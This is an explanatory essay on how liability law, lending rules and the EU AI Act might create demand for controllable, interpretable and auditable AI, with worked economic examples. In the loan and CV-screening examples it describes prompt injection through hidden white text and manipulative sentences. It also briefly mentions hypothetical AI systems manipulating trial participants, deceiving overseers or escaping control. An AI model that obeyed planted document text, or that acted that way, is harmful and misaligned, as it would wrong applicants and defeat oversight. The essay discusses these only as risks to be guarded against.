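# Do liability and regulation create demand for controllable and auditable AI?

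## How a legal duty could become demand for a property of an AI model

Liability law and regulation can both make companies pay for failures of artificial intelligence (AI). Liability law lets an injured person sue for compensation after the harm. Regulation sets duties in advance, such as keeping records or giving reasons for a decision, and a public authority can penalise a company that neglects them. A company exposed to either has a motive to pay for AI that people can steer and inspect. It is hard to tell from the law alone whether companies do pay for such AI, and whether they pay enough to change how the largest AI companies train their models, because the company that faces the court or the regulator is often not the one that built the model.

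This section concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. Programmers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Instead, a company trains the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it behaves as the company wants. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this process to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact shape. A customer who wants a model whose decisions can be explained is therefore asking for something that programmers cannot write in directly, as they could an ordinary software feature.

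### A bank, a model and a refused applicant

Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to help decide on loans. The model reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements, summarises them and recommends approval or refusal. The *developer* is the company that trained the model and sells access to it. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product. The loan officer who reads the recommendation is the *user*. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses is the *injured third party*, who never dealt with the developer and may not know that a model was involved. Often the bank buys a lending product from a software vendor that built it on the developer's model.

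Legal writers use different names for the parties in this chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the bank the "user" and the company in the middle the "deployer".

The bank is the first to face legal liability for a bad refusal. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell refused applicants either the principal reasons or that they have a right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on that rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* will add duties for banks when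 an automated system materially influences a refusal. The bank must describe the system's role within 30 days, keep records for three years and, on request, offer human review where commercially reasonable. The system's supplier must mainly provide documents, which cover the system's intended uses, its known limitations, the categories of data used in training, and important updates.

Removing the cost is harder. If the model gives people with irregular incomes lower scores for no good reason, the bank sees a pattern of refusals but not the cause. The developer could look for the cause and retrain the model, but it does not see how the bank uses the model. Reed and colleagues argue that no single company in such a chain has all the relevant information. One company may know of a risk but keep it commercially confidential. The company that created the risk may not have noticed it, or the risk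 may appear only when several companies' components interact.

Who is best placed to act also depends on the harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant argues that deployers should be primarily responsible for privacy because they choose the supplier, negotiate whether it may keep or train on their data, and enforce the handling rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) assigns some other risks to the developer, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, because safeguards in the model itself prevent this more reliably than overlapping safeguards at every downstream firm. Both can be right, because the expert is discussing data that a deployer gives its supplier, while *Regulating AI Agents* is discussing data already in the model's weights.

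### What a bank can add and what it must get from the developer

Four properties recur in legal duties and in arguments about AI safety.

| Property | Meaning | What a bank or vendor can add around a finished model | What depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | How reliably people can direct, limit, correct or stop a system | Access limits, approval steps, an off switch | Following instructions in cases nobody foresaw; accepting correction instead of working around it |
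| Interpretability | The ability to explain a model's output from its internal workings | Almost nothing without the weights | Tools that read the model's internals; training that makes them easier to read |
| Logging | Automatic recording of a system's inputs, outputs and actions | Nearly all of it | Version labels; records of internal computation |
| Robustness | Keeping the intended behaviour under unusual, faulty or hostile inputs | Filters for known attacks and malformed documents | Steady behaviour on inputs that no filter anticipates |

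Auditability, or how well an outsider can establish afterwards what a system did and why, depends on more than one of these. A bank with perfect logs can prove which documents the model read and that it recommended refusal, but may still not know why the model recommended it.

The bank could ask the model for an explanation, but Reed and colleagues point out that the model's fluent answer has no necessary connection with the truth. Interpretability researchers instead examine the model's weights and internal signals. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in its mid-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, and he suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more. These tools work on a finished model, so better interpretability does not always require different training. It does require access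 to the weights, which most frontier developers do not release. Unless the bank chooses a model with downloadable weights, it has to get interpretability from the developer or go without.

Robustness is harder to assign to either the model or the software around it. A loan applicant could hide a line of white text in a payslip telling the model to approve the loan. A guardrail, software outside the model that checks or blocks its inputs and outputs, can catch the phrasings its makers thought of. But Amodei says there are so many ways to trick a model that people discover them only in practice. Training the model to treat everything in a payslip as evidence, never as an instruction, addresses the cause more directly.

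### Three responses to one duty

A *training change* alters the model itself. A *product-layer change* adds filters, age checks, logs or settings around the model without changing it. *Compliance work* consists of documents, assessments, contracts and staff, with no technical change.

The lender's duty to give reasons could lead to any of the three. The developer might train the model so that the reasons in its output match the factors that affected its recommendation, though this would be hard.

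A vendor could avoid the difficulty by using the frontier model only to extract figures from the applicant's documents, then passing those figures to a scorecard that awards points for each factor. The frontier model would still be opaque, but the scorecard would make the decision that needs explaining. The CFPB commentary describes an acceptable way to get reasons out of a scorecard. For each factor *i*, the lender takes the average score *mᵢ* among applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the passing minimum, and subtracts the refused applicant's score *sᵢ*. The factors with the largest shortfall, *mᵢ − sᵢ*, are the reasons. Listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender can state a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted.

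The bank can also leave the decision to the loan officer. The reasons it gives must then relate to what the officer actually reviewed in the applicant's record. The bank pays for the officer's time, some training and a form letter, and buys nothing new from the developer.

### Five conditions for a change in training

A legal duty will change how a developer trains its models only if all of the following hold:

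1. Someone enforces the duty.
2. Its cost reaches the developer, directly or through customers.
3. The duty names a property that someone can check.
4. No cheaper substitute satisfies it.
5. The sum at stake matters beside the developer's other revenue.

All five conditions are hard to meet together. If each held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in about one case in six. These figures are invented, and real conditions are not independent (a determined regulator might secure several at once), but a duty can meet four of the conditions and still not change how a model is trained.

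Enforcement varies considerably. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure, record-keeping and review duties, and a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position for the 2026–27 fiscal year. Applicants cannot sue over a missing notice, though they keep their rights under older discrimination law.

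Legal duties also change. Colorado dropped the impact assessments in its 2024 AI law, and EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). In October, two civil-rights and community groups sued over the federal government's removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Other duties have grown. Colorado's Department of Law has written loan servicing and debt collection into its definition of financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A developer planning next year's model has to guess which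 duties will apply when it goes on sale.

Standard contract terms limit how much of its losses the bank can recover from the developer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and where a human should review them. Anthropic covers third-party claims only over intellectual property, and otherwise caps its liability at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. A bank that paid $1 million in fees over that period and lost $20 million in discrimination suits could therefore recover at most $1 million, though a large bank may negotiate better terms.

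Legislators can override such bargains. The law firm Freshfields notes that contracts cannot displace the duties that the EU AI Act places on a "provider", the Act's term for a system's developer. The Colorado General Assembly told courts to divide responsibility for discrimination between developer and deployer in proportion to their fault, and voided contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination. But under the Colorado law, a developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. That probably covers the vendor of a lending product but not a frontier developer that never promoted its model for lending. In that case, liability can affect the frontier developer only through its customers, if banks refuse to buy a model or offer to pay more for a better one.

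For a legal duty to create demand for a property of a model, banks must be able to tell a better model from a worse one. They can easily check a model's version number, but it is harder to check whether a frontier model is explainable. Amodei wants far more interpretability research, but he opposed requiring companies to inspect their models with interpretability methods because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

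*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that a company that must pay for harm has reason to look for the best precautions itself, including changes of architecture and interpretability research, whereas a company under a prescriptive rule has little reason to do more than the rule requires. This argument is strongest for strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law. Without it, plaintiffs would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and a court would still need a standard to judge the company against. Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that courts can often infer fault without examining how the model works, as when a self-driving car runs a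 red light. This makes cases easier for plaintiffs to win, but it also weakens one reason for developers to make models interpretable.

A legal duty may be most likely to fail to create demand for a property of the model when a cheaper substitute satisfies the duty. Amodei calls opacity "literally a legal blocker" to using AI in mortgage assessments, where the law requires explanations. This is true of a bank that lets a frontier model decide alone, but a bank can still use the model if a scorecard or a loan officer makes the decision. Loan officers may gradually start approving whatever the model recommends, a danger that Reed and colleagues also raise. In Colorado, a reviewer may not default to the system's output and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind it, though developers need not reveal weights or trade secrets. Human review also costs more as the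 model takes on more decisions, so it may no longer be cheap when a bank goes from a hundred loans a day to a million.

The last condition is that the legal duty must bring the developer enough extra revenue, or prevent enough loss, to justify changing the model. A developer typically sells the same few models to banks, programmers and the general public. Training a model differently for banks takes research time and computing power, and might make the model worse at something that other customers value more. Revenue that the developer would have earned without the duty doesn't count. Banks would want a reliable model even if no law required one, so a developer's spending on reliability is weak evidence that the law caused it.

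### Why timing matters

People who worry about much more powerful AI want good tools for inspecting and controlling models before the models can do great damage. In 2025 Amodei described a race between interpretability and model capabilities. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also said that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that value explanations, and invited competitors who disliked that prospect to invest in interpretability too.

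If that market exists, it could fund safety research sooner than concern about catastrophe would, and people wouldn't need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Weil makes a similar case for liability, adding that strangers harmed by an AI system have no market leverage of their own. Someone whose identity an AI agent steals, for example, was never a customer and so can't take their business elsewhere, as a borrower refused by a bank can at least try to do.

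A bank's spending is less certain to fund what safety researchers want. A bank needs an accurate list of reasons for one refusal, while a safety researcher wants to know whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it. Interpretability tools might serve both purposes. In an experiment Amodei describes, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of these tools. But a bank that can meet its legal duty with a scorecard doesn't need to pay for them.

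## What economic theory predicts about liability and safety investment

Economists assume that spending on safety can make accidents less likely. A developer that may have to pay damages will weigh them against the cost of preventing the harm. Economists have used this idea to work out when the threat of damages leads companies to reduce risk rather than just appear safer.

### The standard model of accidents

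Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. The expected total cost to society is *x + p(x)L*, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. That level usually doesn't make accidents as rare as possible, because the last precautions can cost more than the harm they prevent.

Courts mostly apply either strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, or negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) traces the economic study of these rules to informal work by legal scholars such as Guido Calabresi. It credits Brown with proving in 1973 that both rules can lead companies to take the best level of care.

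Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives an example in which an accident would cost 100. In an AI version of this example, a developer is preparing to release a model, and an accident would cost $100 million.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Society's total | Developer's total, no liability | Developer's total, strict liability | Developer's total, negligence |
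|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

Without liability, the developer spends nothing on safety and other people bear an expected loss of $15 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both safety measures and accident losses, so it chooses moderate care. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if courts require moderate care, because a developer that spends $3 million on that care owes nothing if an accident still happens.

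Negligence asks more of a court. Under strict liability the court needs to know the size of the loss, but under negligence it must also establish how careful the company was and how careful it should have been. American courts nonetheless use negligence for most accidents and reserve strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. (A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue.)

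Changing one assumption at a time in Shavell's example, with invented figures where it gives none, shows how easily the result breaks down.

### Harm to strangers

Customers can push a company towards care even without liability, because they pay less for a product they think is dangerous. If customers bore the whole loss and judged the risk correctly, they would pay $15 million less for the careless model and $10 million less for the moderately careful one. The developer would therefore gain $5 million in revenue by spending $3 million on moderate care.

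If half of the loss instead falls on strangers, such as people whom a customer's AI agent defrauds, customers ignore that half. Taking no care then costs the developer $7.5 million in lower prices, while moderate care costs $8 million ($3 million for the care itself and $5 million in lower prices), so the developer takes no care. In this example, the market leads the developer to take moderate care only if customers bear, and foresee, more than 60% of the loss.

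The same threshold applies to strict liability when some victims never sue. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company developed it. If the developer pays less than 60% of the loss in damages, strict liability does not lead it to take any care.

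Negligence better preserves the incentive to take care here. A developer that takes due care avoids all of its liability rather than only a third, so moderate care is worth its cost as long as damages would exceed 20% of the loss.

### Uncertain causation

To win a negligence claim, however, the victim must also show that the missing precaution caused the injury. Moderate care would have prevented only 5 of every 15 accidents, so the odds are two to one that any particular victim would have been injured anyway. A court that required a better-than-even chance of causation would reject every claim, and the careless developer would pay nothing.

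Law professor Gabriel Weil, whose case for AI liability rests partly on the limits of negligence, argues that opaque models will make this link especially hard to prove. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would prevent a whole class of deserving victims from recovering damages, as they did for asbestos. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Calabresi, by then a judge, ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Under this approach, the careless developer again faces an expected bill of $15 million. The economic model can't predict how far courts will extend this approach to AI, because that depends on judges.

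Difficulty of proof can also make a riskier release more attractive. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can log how people use it, while a developer that publishes the weights usually can't. Suppose the logged release carries a 10% chance of the $100 million accident and victims can always trace it. The open release carries a 15% chance, but victims can trace it only half the time. Expected damages under strict liability are $10 million for the logged release and $7.5 million for the open one, so liability would reduce the developer's demand for logging. Ramakrishnan makes this argument about open weights, though without these figures, and adds that a negligence rule partly offsets the incentive because a court could treat choosing the riskier release as careless.

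### Harm larger than the developer can pay

A company can lose no more than it owns. If the developer in Shavell's example is worth only $40 million, its expected cost under strict liability is $6 million (15% of $40 million) with no care and $7 million with moderate care, so it takes no care. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. A negligence rule would still lead it to take care, because spending $3 million on care removes a $6 million expected liability.

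Ramakrishnan applies the problem to catastrophes. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, whose model might do $200 billion of damage, choosing among three safety regimes. The totals in the table follow from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Society's expected total | Developer's expected total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
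| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime, but strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic one. Negligence would do better if courts treated the advanced regime as due care, because the developer would rather spend $50 million on that regime and avoid liability than face an expected cost of $60 million under the basic one. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but his figures don't support this for a developer that cares only about money. Such a developer expects to lose $100 million if it takes no precautions, so it wouldn't spend $200 million on the comprehensive regime under any liability standard.

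He concludes that liability alone cannot produce enough care against harms this large, and he adds a danger missing from the table. A developer that has already caused harm large enough to bankrupt it, and is awaiting judgment, has little left to lose, so it may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

The argument for combining liability with regulation is old. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* found that using both is generally better than using either alone when injured people might not sue or companies might be unable to pay.

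### Precautions that a court can see

Shavell shows that a negligence rule encourages only the kinds of care that courts can observe and judge. In his example, a court can find out how fast a driver was going but not how often the driver usually checks the mirror. Strict liability encourages every kind of care, because whoever causes an accident pays for it regardless of which precaution they neglected.

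A court can check whether an AI developer ran a recognised safety test before release, much as it can check a driver's speed. It is harder to check whether the developer trained the model to behave steadily in situations nobody tested, as it is with whether a driver looked in the mirror. Suppose that an accident would cause $100 million of harm and has a 15% chance of happening. The test and the training each cost $3 million, but the test lowers that chance to 14% and the training lowers it to 10%. A developer under strict liability chooses the training, which brings spending plus expected harm to $13 million. Under negligence, if courts accept the test as due care, the developer runs the test, skips the training and owes no damages. Society's total is then $17 million, compared with $15 million if the developer had done nothing.

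Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, sees the same pattern in medicine, where doctors order needless tests to protect themselves from malpractice claims, while handwashing in hospitals remains unreliable. He proposes making hospitals pay for harm regardless of what they can show they did.

Courts' mistakes can also lead developers to take too much visible care. If a developer that took moderate care still had a 50% chance of being found negligent after an accident, it would expect to pay $3 million for care and $5 million in damages, or $8 million in total. High care that the jury would be certain to recognize would cost only $6 million, so the developer would choose it even though the extra precautions cost more than the harm they prevent.

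This is a reason to expect negligence liability to create more demand for records of a developer's conduct than for controllability or robustness in the model. Ramakrishnan is more hopeful that negligence will encourage visible care. Under negligence, a company's lawyer can tell its executives that going beyond best practice might save the company from ruin. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability if the harm would bankrupt the company however careful it was. This incentive improves safety if best practice includes measures that work. It gives developers less reason to invest in interpretability, since courts can often find fault without examining how the model works. Ramakrishnan thinks they can rely on a developer's policies, release decisions and accident rates instead.

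### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built or released the model at all. Courts are just as narrow with car accidents. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough.

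Shavell's model supports the worry that, under negligence, a developer may release an AI system whose total cost exceeds its earnings. Suppose a release would earn the developer $8 million before the cost of care and cause an expected loss of $10 million to other people. Under negligence, the developer spends $3 million on due care, isn't liable for the loss, and keeps $5 million. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the expected loss, which would bring its total cost to $13 million, so it wouldn't release the system.

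Ramakrishnan disputes both the law and the economics. Courts sometimes find it negligent to sell a product at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said this of drugs too harmful for anyone to use. A release can also benefit people who pay the developer nothing. If it brought them $10 million, it would be worth $18 million in total against costs of $13 million, but strict liability would still stop it. Weil would rather subsidise such benefits directly. Ramakrishnan thinks a general subsidy would not help much, because a developer would still want to block any use that might lead to a lawsuit. He seems right about the incentive, though it matters only if the blocked uses are worth more than the harm they would cause.

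Franzoni's *Efficient liability law when parties* complicates Weil's claim that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. When a company and its potential victims disagree about the risk, the level of care depends on the company's beliefs under strict liability and on the victims' beliefs under negligence. Under strict liability, a company that thinks accidents are a third as likely as they really are expects costs of $5 million without care and about $6.3 million with moderate care, so it takes none. For such an optimistic company, Franzoni proposes strict liability with damages above the actual loss. Tripling damages would restore moderate care in this example.

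### Punitive damages for near misses

Ordinary damages cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or stops the courts from working. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* therefore proposes extra damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to recruit people honestly and manipulates them into taking part. The responsible company would compensate participants who suffer side effects and also pay for the larger risk that the system's behaviour revealed.

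The proposal depends on how often such warnings occur. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company can insure, but only ten times that sum if there are ten. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion catastrophe, 1,000 warnings would mean punitive damages of $200 million each time, which a developer with $5 billion could pay. With ten warnings, the damages would be $20 billion each time, four times what the developer owns.

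Even frequent warning incidents help only if the precautions that prevent them also prevent the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges that a more capable system might do what its users want until it had a chance to escape human control. Its developer might never pay punitive damages, because there would be no warning incident.

Wentworth opposes punitive damages in general. He argues that liability should let a company pay for the harm it causes and keep operating if its product is worth more than that harm, whereas punitive damages act like a ban. He allows a possible exception for cases where few victims sue. Weil's proposal resembles that exception because the victims of a large enough catastrophe could never collect damages. The proposal would require courts to estimate the size of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and Weil wants technical researchers to develop methods for doing so. If courts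 adopted it, developers and their opponents in court would have a reason to pay for better ways of evaluating models.

### Records that discourage investigation

The standard economic model assumes that a company knows how its spending affects the risk. AI developers often have to investigate to learn this, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage them from doing so. If an investigation finds a danger, victims' lawyers can use its records to show that the AI model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the risk, which may lead a jury to award punitive damages.

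Suppose an investigation would lower the chance of a $100 million accident from 15% to 10%, but its records would raise the share of victims who can prove their case from 40% to 80%. The damages the developer expects to pay would rise from $6 million to $8 million. A developer that cared only about money would avoid the investigation even if it were free, although the investigation would reduce the expected harm to other people by $5 million.

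Makers of toxic substances and other manufacturers have faced similar incentives, but regulators often require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan says that AI developers face no comparable requirements, though he notes that California and New York now make them disclose some of their safety protocols. He argues that this gap matters more for AI because the companies that create the risks have so much of the expertise needed to understand them.

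*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure. It cites nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that records of good governance can reduce liability. Records help a company's defence if they show that it fixed the problems it found, but they help the plaintiff if they show that it knew of a problem and released the model anyway. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, while OpenAI's answer cites the tests that the model passed. The experience of nuclear operators is also weak evidence of what a company would investigate voluntarily, because regulators can require those operators to investigate.

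Strict liability wouldn't remove the problem. Victims would have less need to prove carelessness, but proof of causation would become more valuable to them, and evidence of what the developer knew can still increase the award. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a developer failed to look for and disclose a harm, or failed to hire independent auditors. This would give developers a direct reason to pay for auditability. He doubts it would be enough, and wants regulators or neutral experts to have the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

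### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes to reward safety with protection from some lawsuits. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards, and developers could opt in to certification and yearly audits by one of these bodies. In return, victims could not sue a certified developer in tort when someone else misused its model. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and the private body could withdraw it if the developer broke the rules.

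Ball compares AI to the telephone network. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, because the uses and misuses of such a basic technology are too varied for any company to bear their costs. He also thinks courts would set standards slowly and unpredictably, and that victims tend to sue whichever company has the most money. Wentworth disagrees about misuse, arguing that some buyers of any popular product will abuse it, so only its maker can reduce abuse overall. One commenter on his post replies that a better design can prevent the same careless mistake for every user, but a malicious user will look for a way around it.

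Ball's scheme addresses one weakness of negligence, because auditors who visit every year could examine precautions that a jury would miss. Ball's list of suitable safeguards includes research on alignment and control and resistance to attempts to trick the model, so a certifier might ask for a training change. Developers would still be liable for their models' own misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test and defrauding people, so they would still have a legal reason to invest in controllability.

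The incentive to seek certification, however, depends on developers fearing misuse suits. If victims could trace only a tenth of the harm in Shavell's example, a careless developer would expect to pay $1.5 million in damages and would refuse a certificate that required $3 million of care. Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Ball proposes that when a certifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their liability protection, so careful developers would avoid a certifier that attracts careless ones. He calls this a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier used by several of the largest developers.

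### Whether developers already have enough reason to be careful

Sceptics say that liability would change little, because a developer whose model caused a disaster would lose customers, investors and political support whether or not anyone sued. Shavell's example shows when this is right. The developer gains from moderate care once an accident would cost it more than $60 million in any form. If it would already lose $80 million of business, it would take moderate care without liability. Adding $100 million of damages would push it to high care, which costs more than it saves.

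If the accident would cost the developer only $10 million of business, the same damages would move it from no care to moderate care. Harm to scattered strangers is probably closer to this case, because newspapers may not report it and customers may not notice. Liability should therefore matter most for moderate harms to people outside the market. For the largest catastrophes, the sceptics' argument fails just as liability does, because a developer worth $5 billion can't lose more than that in court or in the market.

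Liability also affects reputation. Ramakrishnan quotes a review of several empirical studies which found that the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the financial loss. This supports the sceptics' view that reputation matters more than damages, but it also means that some of the reputational harm would disappear without lawsuits. Negligence suits in particular give victims a reason to uncover what a company knew and decided.

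### What only evidence can settle

The formula *x + p(x)L* does not specify what form care will take. Suppose a $1 million filter would lower the chance of a $100 million accident from 15% to 11%, for a total expected cost of $12 million. Retraining the model as well would cost another $3 million and lower the chance to 9%, for a total expected cost of $13 million. Even under a perfect liability rule, the developer would add the filter without retraining the model, and society would be better off. Liability leads to a training change only where training prevents more harm for the money than measures around the model, and that depends on the technology.

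The other answers depend on empirical facts: how much of the harm victims can trace, how large that harm is relative to the developer's assets, which precautions juries notice, and how many warnings precede a catastrophe. In 2002 Shavell described the empirical work on liability and accidents as somewhat limited, and most of the studies he listed concerned cars. Evidence from AI cases will build up slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first. A developer deciding how to train its next model therefore has few rulings to help it estimate any of these.

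## What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

A statute can spell out what companies must do even where court rulings are scarce. The EU AI Act sets out these duties most fully for high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what people use a system for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring as high-risk. It also gives hiring as an example of a decision that may be hard to check for unfairness, because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached its result.

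An amendment of July 2026 postponed most of these duties to December 2027 at the earliest. The law is therefore evidence of what companies will have to build or buy, but not of what they have bought so far.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a software vendor sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 against a job description, and shows recruiters a ranked list. The scores come from a frontier model that the vendor accesses through a pay-per-use API. An employer with 2,000 applicants for 20 posts buys the tool.

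The EU AI Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) defines the "provider" of a system as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Here the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The frontier developer supplies a component and has separate duties as the maker of a general-purpose model.

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements that the vendor must meet, while Articles 26 and 86 concern the employer. Most of these duties do not apply yet, so the last two columns of this table are judgments about the minimum needed to comply.

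| Article | What the law requires | What would probably satisfy it | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against thresholds set in advance | A risk register, tests before release, regular reviews | Mostly compliance work |
| 10, data | Use relevant, representative data and examine it for bias | A documented set of test CVs covering different jobs and groups | Compliance work, or a training change if the vendor trains the model further |
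| 11, documentation | Write a technical file before sale and keep it current | A file on design, data and test results | Compliance work |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | A record of each CV, score, model version and recruiter's action | Product-layer change |
| 13, information for deployers | Make the output interpretable and supply instructions | Scores for each job criterion, and a manual with error rates | Product-layer change and compliance work |
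| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | An override button, a pause button, warnings against over-reliance | Product-layer change |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Perform consistently and resist errors and attacks | Declared accuracy, input filters, a fallback to manual screening | Product-layer change, possibly a training change |
| 26, deployer's duties | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor, keep logs | Trained recruiters, notices to applicants, a procedure for suspending the tool | Compliance work |
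| 86, explanation | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A letter listing the criteria and the recruiter's part | Compliance work, if the tool already scores by criterion |

Among stand-alone high-risk uses, the Act currently involves outside assessors only for biometric systems, so the vendor can assess its own CV tool, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity.

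### How far the duties reach into the model

The duties apply to the whole tool, and a vendor can often fix a tool without changing the model inside it. Under Article 9, the vendor must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the remaining risks, and then inform and train deployers. This order favours dealing with causes. But if the model marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, the vendor can delete names before the CVs reach the model, which counts as a design measure even though the model is unchanged.

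Other biases are harder to remove. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex, the vendor's model shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women. Deleting names and pronouns raises the number of women only to 270, because the model can still infer sex from membership of a women's football team. Article 10 requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias of this kind. The vendor could train the model further on its own examples, if the developer allows that, or look for a better model. The cheapest option is probably to use the scorecard from the lending example and have the model extract only qualifications and dates.

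Article 10 might cover more than the vendor's own data. It requires systems that use trained models to be developed with training, validation and testing data that are sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. On a strict reading, this includes the enormous body of text used to train the frontier model, which the vendor has never seen and could not vouch for. On a looser reading, it covers only the CVs that the vendor uses to adapt and test the tool. The strict reading would create demand for different training data, while the looser one would create demand for a good test set. Standards on bias and data quality might settle which reading applies, but the standards bodies have not finished them.

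Article 15 is arguably the requirement most likely to affect how a model behaves. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and, where appropriate, to have measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The vendor can block hidden white text, the trick from the payslip example, by converting each page of a CV to an image and reading only what a person would see. A visible sentence in a cover letter that manipulates the model is harder to block, so the vendor might pay more for a model trained to resist such sentences. However, the law requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness and allows vendors to achieve it through backup and fail-safe plans. A vendor that sends suspicious CVs to a recruiter could reasonably argue that it has complied.

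Articles 13 and 14 require less than safety researchers mean by "interpretability" and "controllability". The employer must be able to interpret the tool's output, which could mean knowing what a score of 72 measures and how often such scores are wrong. The instructions must cover the tool's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". Overseers must be able to disregard a score and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. For a tool that only produces scores, a web developer can add that button in an afternoon. If the vendor later lets the model email applicants and book interviews, whether the model follows instructions will matter more, but access limits and a stop button would still be the obvious way to comply.

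### Logs and model versions

The logging duty is more concrete. The vendor and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end time of each use, so the vendor of a CV tool must work out which events to log.

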